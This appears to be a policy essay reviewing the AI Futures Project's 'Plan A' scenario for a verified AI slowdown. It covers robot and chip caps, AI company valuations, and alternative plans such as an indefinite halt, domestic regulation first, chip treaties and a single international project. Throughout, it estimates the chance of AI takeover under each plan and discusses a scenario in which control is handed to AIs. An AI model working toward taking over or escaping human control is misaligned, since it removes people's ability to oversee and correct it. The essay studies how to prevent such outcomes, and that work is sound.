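Work output is closest to what the cap should limit. Regulators could test each robot model on a fixed set of jobs, such as unloading a lorry or wiring a cabinet, and require one permit for each full-time worker it could replace. They would run the tests with the best available AI and repeat them every year. Under total research transparency, regulators would know which software was best, so companies would struggle to hold back improvements. The tests would still underrate some specialised machines, since a robot that can't unload a lorry may lay bricks faster than ten people.

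Factory capacity would be easier to inspect. Regulators could count the motors and gears for robot joints as they leave the factory. But cars and other machines use similar parts, so many more companies could make robot parts than advanced chips.

Governments could instead rely on the compute cap, since every robot needs a computer to control it, but a cap loose enough for Plan A would do almost nothing to limit robots. By Binder's figures, one advanced AI chip can run nearly four robots, so 80 million robots would need about 21 million chips. That is less than half a percent of the US cap for 2032, which is 5 billion H100-equivalents.

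A tax is simpler than a cap but gives less control over the number of robots. Even with a $200,000 permit, a $30,000 robot that did $260,000 of work a year would pay for itself in under 11 months. This supports the reviewer's suspicion that permits would cost more than the scenario assumes, at least until robots drove wages down. A tax set at $200,000 might therefore slow growth much less than planned. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed quantity is better when the harm from exceeding it rises steeply. The case for a cap is therefore stronger if governments fear that robots could quickly rebuild chip factories after the deal collapsed than if they mainly want to give workers time to adjust.

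Electricity may be the most practical thing to limit. It has an obvious unit, inspectors can meter it, and power supply is already the slowest part of Binder's economy to expand. A limit on the power entering each special economic zone would cover factories as well as robots, so nobody would have to define a robot. Data centres would need a separate allowance, and companies would partly get around the limit by using energy more efficiently.

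None of these rules would restrict people who take instructions from AI. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that better management, more productive workers and a larger manual workforce could together raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over physical work. So governments that limited robots should still expect rapid growth.

The cap also has to be fair to countries that start from different positions. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because neither population nor existing robot numbers is an obvious basis for dividing the permits. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main agreement and add them a year or two later. The delay seems sensible, since it would also give regulators time to test a unit on real factories.

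### What would happen to AI companies

Another request in the post is for a model of AI companies' valuations, profit margins and the number of companies at the frontier under Plan A, Plan S (an indefinite halt) and Plan D (a race). Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* provides some starting data for 2026, with spending on AI infrastructure at about 1.4 percent of US output, or roughly $440 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, each year's spending has to earn about $115 billion annually over those five years.

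Epoch AI also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A company that stopped improving its models would have to sell about 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue steady. AI companies' present value therefore depends heavily on staying near the frontier.

Investors seem to expect enormous sales. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a calculation that assumes the companies' investment is rational, in which case their plans imply that productivity in the AI sector will rise by about 170 percent. US output in 2030 would be 5 percentage points higher in the moderate case and 58 points higher in the most extreme one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in two years if its growth continued, though he doesn't expect that. He estimates that automating the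 whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year.

How much of that money becomes profit depends on competition. In a race, a company a few months ahead can charge more for abilities that nobody else sells, and Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could end up doing all the jobs. Under Plan A, companies would publish the algorithms that now protect them from competitors, and dozens would sell similar models. Under Plan S, companies would stop paying for frontier research, so profits might rise at first, but competitors would then catch up and prices would fall.

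The table shows how such a model could work, with made-up inputs and each company worth 20 times its yearly profit.

| | Plan D | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI sales | $8 trillion | $16 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Frontier companies | 3 | 24 | 6 |
| Profit margin | 30 percent | 5 percent | 15 percent |
| Yearly profit per company | $800 billion | $33 billion | $25 billion |
| Value per company | $16 trillion | $670 billion | $500 billion |

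Compared with the race, Plan A in this example doubles sales but cuts each leading company's value by 96 percent. Shareholders in today's leaders would have a strong reason to oppose the plan, while a company well behind the frontier might gain. An investor who thought a race would probably end in a government takeover or a catastrophe would value the leaders under Plan D at much less than $16 trillion.

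*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that a basic income is easier to fund when a few companies control most advanced AI, because price competition otherwise shrinks the profits that a government could tax. Plan A's dividend avoids this problem. The government limits the supply of chips and robots and sells permits to build them, so it collects money even if AI companies earn little.

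That works only if the government sells the permits. When the European Union began trading carbon permits in 2005, governments gave nearly all of them away. Jos Sijm and colleagues estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch power companies still passed 60 to 100 percent of the permits' value on to customers, which gave them large windfall profits. Free permits for AI companies could win their support for Plan A, but at the expense of the dividend.

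The model should also cover the first-year shock. Leading companies use about half their compute for research, so a pause in training could nearly double the supply available to customers. If customers spent the same total amount, the price would nearly halve just as companies were trying to repay their data centre loans. Lenders would need to know in advance how long the pause might last.

Researchers could estimate the margins from the price history of existing models. For each new ability, such as a given score on a coding test, they could record what the first company charged and how far the price fell as a second, fifth and tenth company matched it. They could then use cloud companies' records of computing costs to work out how much of each fall came from lower profits.

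## Other plans that have not been worked out in the same detail

Plan A sets out its proposal year by year, which has let critics attack it in detail. The AI Futures Project says nobody has publicly described a rival plan in nearly as much depth. It suggests writing scenarios first for an indefinite halt (Plan S), American regulation before any treaty, arms control for AI chips, and a single international project to build frontier AI. It would also like scenarios for plans less desirable than Plan A but easier to carry out.

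### What a story can and can't test

Someone writing the chapter for 2034 has to say who decided that AI was safe and what they measured, which a proposal for a halt "until AI is safe" can leave out. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it often wrote up ideas that seemed good and then found that they contradicted another part of the plan.

But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, yet the forecasters gave it about three times the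 probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and a ninety-page scenario similarly gives readers reasons for the events it describes.

Krier, a critic who once worked for the British government, complains that scenarios mix description, prediction and recommendation. The group accepts this but argues that most policy papers are worse, because their authors avoid making real claims about the future.

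Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who consulted for the group on the scenario, says, for example, that readers can't tell whether the group wants humanity to hand control to AIs in 2040, as it does in the scenario, or only thinks nothing slower is achievable. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover and advised the group to remove every date after the deal.

In Plan A's main story, the deal holds for eleven years, so the story is little help in judging which plan would be best if the deal failed after three. A fairer comparison would test every plan against the same few shocks, such as AI automating coding two years early, a major government leaving the agreement, or alignment proving much harder than expected. If the plans' writers agreed on the shocks in advance, nobody could choose ones that suit their own plan.

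Each story also needs an author who believes in its plan. The scenario already has short chapters on Plans B, C, D and S, but people who prefer Plan A wrote them, so the chapters are weak evidence of how well a capable supporter could make those plans work.

### How the authors rate the alternatives

In the chapter on Plan B, the president merges the major American laboratories into one project and offers access to countries that join a US-led coalition. Other countries can't check what the project is doing. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AIs and moving towards war. Marsh identifies a similar problem with any race led by governments, in that nobody knows how to get out of it. A later deal would be harder to verify, because each country would have spent years making chips that the other never counted.

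Under Plan C, the leading company gives up some of its lead to work on safety. In the story, the company pauses just before full automation, but competitors soon catch up and it resumes work. Plan C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources spent on safety.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, compares these plans in the supplement *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto gives the following figures from it. The outcome estimates are Lifland's and assume each plan begins in early 2029. The last column shows the range across five authors.

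| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72 percent | 42 percent | 3 to 15 percent |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50 percent | 25 percent | 8 to 15 percent |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45 percent | 25 percent | 8 to 25 percent |
| C: spend some of the lead | 1.1 years | 40 percent | 20 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
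| D: race | 1 year | 25 percent | 10 percent | 25 to 50 percent |

Plan S has no row because the supplement counts it under "Other". Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D, but not in the exact numbers. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely, with Larsen giving it 50 percent and the others between 25 and 30 percent.

Most of Plan A's advantage comes from avoiding an AI takeover. If a great future requires humans to keep control at first, Lifland's figures imply that 58 percent of the cases without a takeover turn out well under Plan A, compared with 56 percent under Plan C+ and 40 percent under Plan D. Total research transparency and the spread of AI to dozens of companies are meant to prevent a dictatorship, but these figures imply that they add little to what domestic regulation achieves.

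The estimates also imply that extra safety research has sharply diminishing returns. In the supplement, Plan D has 200 researcher-years of safety work and a 75 percent risk of takeover, while Plan A has a million researcher-years and a 28 percent risk. If the extra research accounted for the whole difference, each tenfold increase in researcher-years would remove only about a quarter of the remaining risk. A scenario could make this easier to judge by describing what the additional researchers discover.

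The authors disagree most about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover in the Plan C story at about 70 percent, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at a third, and Greenblatt at 20 percent. Their estimates for Plan A range from 19 to 30 percent. Greenblatt may therefore see little difference in takeover risk between the two plans, although the Plan C figures are for one particular story, while the Plan A figures cover many ways that plan could go.

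Small changes in how a plan is defined can matter as much as such disagreements. Greenblatt (2025) estimated a takeover risk of only 7 percent for an earlier version of Plan A. That version assumed strong international cooperation and ten years of extensive investment in safety, so it may describe a better-run Plan A than the one Lifland had in mind.

### An indefinite halt

Plan S stops all progress in frontier AI for at least a few years. In the scenario's version, governments track most existing chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. People can keep using existing models, and the amount of AI available to them roughly doubles because chips move from training to inference. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less.

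*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) shows what the legal text might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 20 times that many. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to accept monitoring. At typical efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so groups below the monitoring threshold could do little harm with today's methods. The coalition would also ban research that could make these limits useless.

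The best argument for a halt is that it is simple. Officials under Plan A have to decide, year after year and for dozens of companies, whether a new system is safe enough, while under Plan S they mostly have to say no. Supporters add that a limit well short of dangerous AI is easier to defend than one at the level of top human experts, and that today's AIs are not good at the kind of thinking that alignment research most needs.

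The AI Futures Project writes that Plan S might be better than Plan A. It still prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse "within a decade or so" into another race. If a deal fails after three years of Plan A, researchers will have had better AIs to study and to help them than they would have had during a three-year halt.

The choice therefore depends heavily on how long the deal would last. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 10 percentage points higher under Plan S than under Plan A if the deal lasts, but 15 points lower if it fails. Plan S is then better only if the deal has more than a 60 percent chance of lasting. The group's figures give a deal about a 52 percent chance of surviving ten years in good working order, which narrowly favours Plan A. If negotiators could halve the yearly risk of failure, that chance would rise to 73 percent and Plan S would be better. The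 10 and 15 point differences are made up, but considered estimates could be developed by writing a pair of scenarios, each with a version where the deal fails.

A scenario for Plan S must also specify what would end the halt. The AI Futures Project lists progress in alignment, lie detectors, uploaded human minds and enhanced human intelligence as possible conditions. The length of the halt would vary greatly depending on the condition. It might need to last 25 years if the world waited for a generation of genetically enhanced researchers to grow up. A halt would have a 20 percent chance of lasting that long at the group's implied failure rate of 6.3 percent a year, and a 60 percent chance at 2 percent a year.

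The comparison with cloning may also be too hopeful, because cloning people gives no government a military advantage and no company a trillion-dollar business. A story about Plan S should therefore show why talented researchers would stay away from secret projects that offered money and a patriotic reason to join.

### Domestic rules first

The second candidate begins with American regulation strict enough to make AI takeover unlikely, and becomes a treaty later if necessary. The AI Futures Project says this resembles what Richard Ngo suggests in his critique of the scenario. The group paid him to write down the objections he still had when the scenario came out.

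Ngo thinks Plan A starts from the wrong conflict. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both the United States and China well before anyone builds superintelligence. Republicans already fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the power of their owners, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of its population. These domestic fears may lead leaders to slow AI. Talking about a race could make one more likely, and a treaty imposed from the top could help a president gain power at home. Ngo would rather build any treaty on domestic rules that already work.

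Much of this depends on takeoff being slow. Ngo expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will become about as important as control over the American or Chinese military. If takeoff lasts only a year, politicians may not feel the disruption until it is too late to pass a law.

The AI Futures Project moved towards Ngo's order within a month. The group argues in its August post that slowing American companies would also slow the Chinese companies that copy them. It estimates that America leads by 4 to 8 months and that China would need a year to close that gap after an American halt. On those estimates, Chinese companies would move at only a third to two thirds of their present speed.

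A moderate slowdown could last longer than a complete stop. Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and Chinese companies work at half speed without American help. If the American companies stopped, China would catch up in 12 months. If they slowed down 3.5-fold, as the group's central estimate implies they would under its proposed compute limits, China would catch up in 28 months. The Americans would have made eight months of ordinary progress by then, so the slowdown would have gained 20 months, compared with 12 from a stop. The real gain would be smaller, because Chinese companies could copy any new models the Americans released.

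The main uncertainty is how much Chinese progress depends on American models. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI alone, finds it plausible that rules for American companies would slow open models elsewhere. But it also notes that American laboratories now use techniques invented by Chinese ones, and acknowledges that the argument has little data to support it. It proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's abilities comes from the public abilities of American models. If the share were small, American rules would mostly use up the American lead.

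Slowing down first might also weaken America's bargaining position, since China would get part of what it wants before agreeing to anything. The group answers that the United States can speed up again if China is about to overtake it. That threat is believable if the slowdown works by limiting how companies use their chips, because the chips would still be there. It would be less believable if researchers had left or companies had signed long contracts to sell the computing time.

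The supplement gives domestic regulation alone a 45 percent chance of avoiding takeover, against 72 percent for Plan A. If regulating first led to a treaty that worked as well as Plan A in one attempt out of three, the average would be roughly 54 percent, better than sabotage. The scenario would have to show how such a treaty comes about, including what evidence would persuade Chinese officials that the American rules are real, what China would have to do in return, and how long Washington would wait before speeding up.

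### Treaty limits on chips

Under the third candidate, governments would agree to limit either the total number of AI chips in existence or the number made each year. This is closer to historical arms control than Plan A is, because inspectors would count objects rather than judge research. It would also leave less unused compute for a race if the agreement broke down, which is why Davidson prefers to limit chips first.

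Limits on the stock of AI chips and limits on their production have very different effects. Suppose the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, the stock has been growing 2.2-fold a year, and chips last five years. Factories would then be making at least 109 million a year. A treaty that froze production at that level would let the stock grow to about 545 million, nearly three times its starting size. To keep the stock at 200 million, factories would have to cut production to 40 million a year.

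The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how countries might respond to a chip treaty. It set a 5:5:3 ratio for the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan, and it stopped a race to build them. But it limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, so the navies competed in those instead. Japan came to resent its smaller share and left the treaty at the end of 1936. A chip treaty would also need a ratio, and companies would have the same incentive to shift to whatever it didn't count, such as gaming chips or more efficient software.

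Cutting the legal stock of chips also makes hidden chips more important. If the treaty reduced that stock from 200 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, a secret project with 1.5 million would have 7.5 percent as much compute as everybody else combined, up from 0.75 percent. The project could also gain more from software, since the treaty would not slow research.

Some people would go further and have governments destroy the most advanced chip factories and the lithography machines inside them, which come from a single Dutch company. A race could not restart at full speed until someone had rebuilt both. One Plan A author thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about a secret project that keeps 100,000 chips. Such a project would matter little among the billions of chips in Plan A, but in a world with hardly any, it might be only a few years from automating AI research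 by 2040, while negotiations over how to restart legal AI development dragged on.

A scenario would have to track the chips from manufacture to scrapping. It should specify who pays the owners and which uses of AI people give up, and show what happens when researchers find a way to do much more with the remaining chips.

### One international project

The last of the four is often called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Member states would build frontier AI together, and regulators would keep everyone else substantially behind. Marsh complains that people tend to compare such institutions without explaining how the world would get to them or leave them afterwards.

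The plan is attractive because the project would have no competitors. Its staff could stop for a year to investigate a worrying result, and governments would need to protect only one set of frontier weights. Under Plan A, dozens of companies would be at the frontier, and any of them might make a fatal mistake.

The main weakness of a single project is that it concentrates power. Whoever controlled it would control the most capable AI in the world, and nobody could use a rival model to expose a hidden loyalty or a shared flaw. Verification would still be needed, since inspectors would have to make sure that nobody else was catching up.

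CERN is also a misleading model. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public, while an AI project would have to guard its weights and would produce something of great military value. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer match. The United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. American AI companies would have to decide whether to hand over their models before China had shown that it was hiding nothing.

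Joint projects can survive political hostility, but they tend to be slow. The United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. When its members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch the reactor on in about ten years, but the current schedule has research starting in 2034. Delay would be welcome in an AI slowdown, but only if everyone outside the joint project accepted staying behind it while it made little progress.

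The scenario must therefore specify who can approve a training run, whether one member can block it, and who may use the finished model and for what purposes. It also needs a chapter in which a member leaves, because that member's scientists would take years of knowledge home with them.

### Easier but less desirable plans

A worse plan can still deserve more work if that work is more likely to bring it about. On Lifland's figures, replacing Plan D with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points, and replacing it with Plan C+ raises it by 20. Work on domestic regulation would therefore do more to prevent takeover if it could raise the chance of Plan C+ by about two and a half times as much as the same effort could raise the chance of Plan A. The authors think Plan C+ is more likely to happen, but we can't infer from this how much effort would change the chance of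 either plan.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a backup that needs no government. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as they stayed ahead of the others. They would pause at the last possible moment, to do alignment research with AIs just short of superintelligence, and then release what they hoped was an aligned superintelligence. Alexander calls this dangerous and would much prefer a global pause. But he thinks AI safety advocates have begun to sacrifice the backup for little or no gain, for example by insisting that cautious companies stop even if everyone else keeps racing.

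A scenario would test the timing, which is the hardest part of that plan. The companies would need to know how far behind their rivals were, and the rivals would have a strong incentive to hide it. If the lead were two months, an error of one month would take away half the companies' time for research. They would also have to agree on when to pause while their AIs were becoming more capable each week.

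Proposals written since July have added arguments, but none has yet tested a plan by following it year by year. The group's August post lists policies, *America First* examines one assumption, and *Against SURA* sets out a strategy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's follow-up post suggests starting from *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, and from MIRI's papers. Using MIRI's draft would save the most work, because it already contains the rules and a writer could concentrate on how governments would react to them.

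A scenario in which domestic rules come first may be the most useful one to write, since the group now leans towards that order and Congress could act on it without waiting for China. Readers could also check its opening chapters against events within a year or two, which they could not do with a story that begins with a treaty in 2029.
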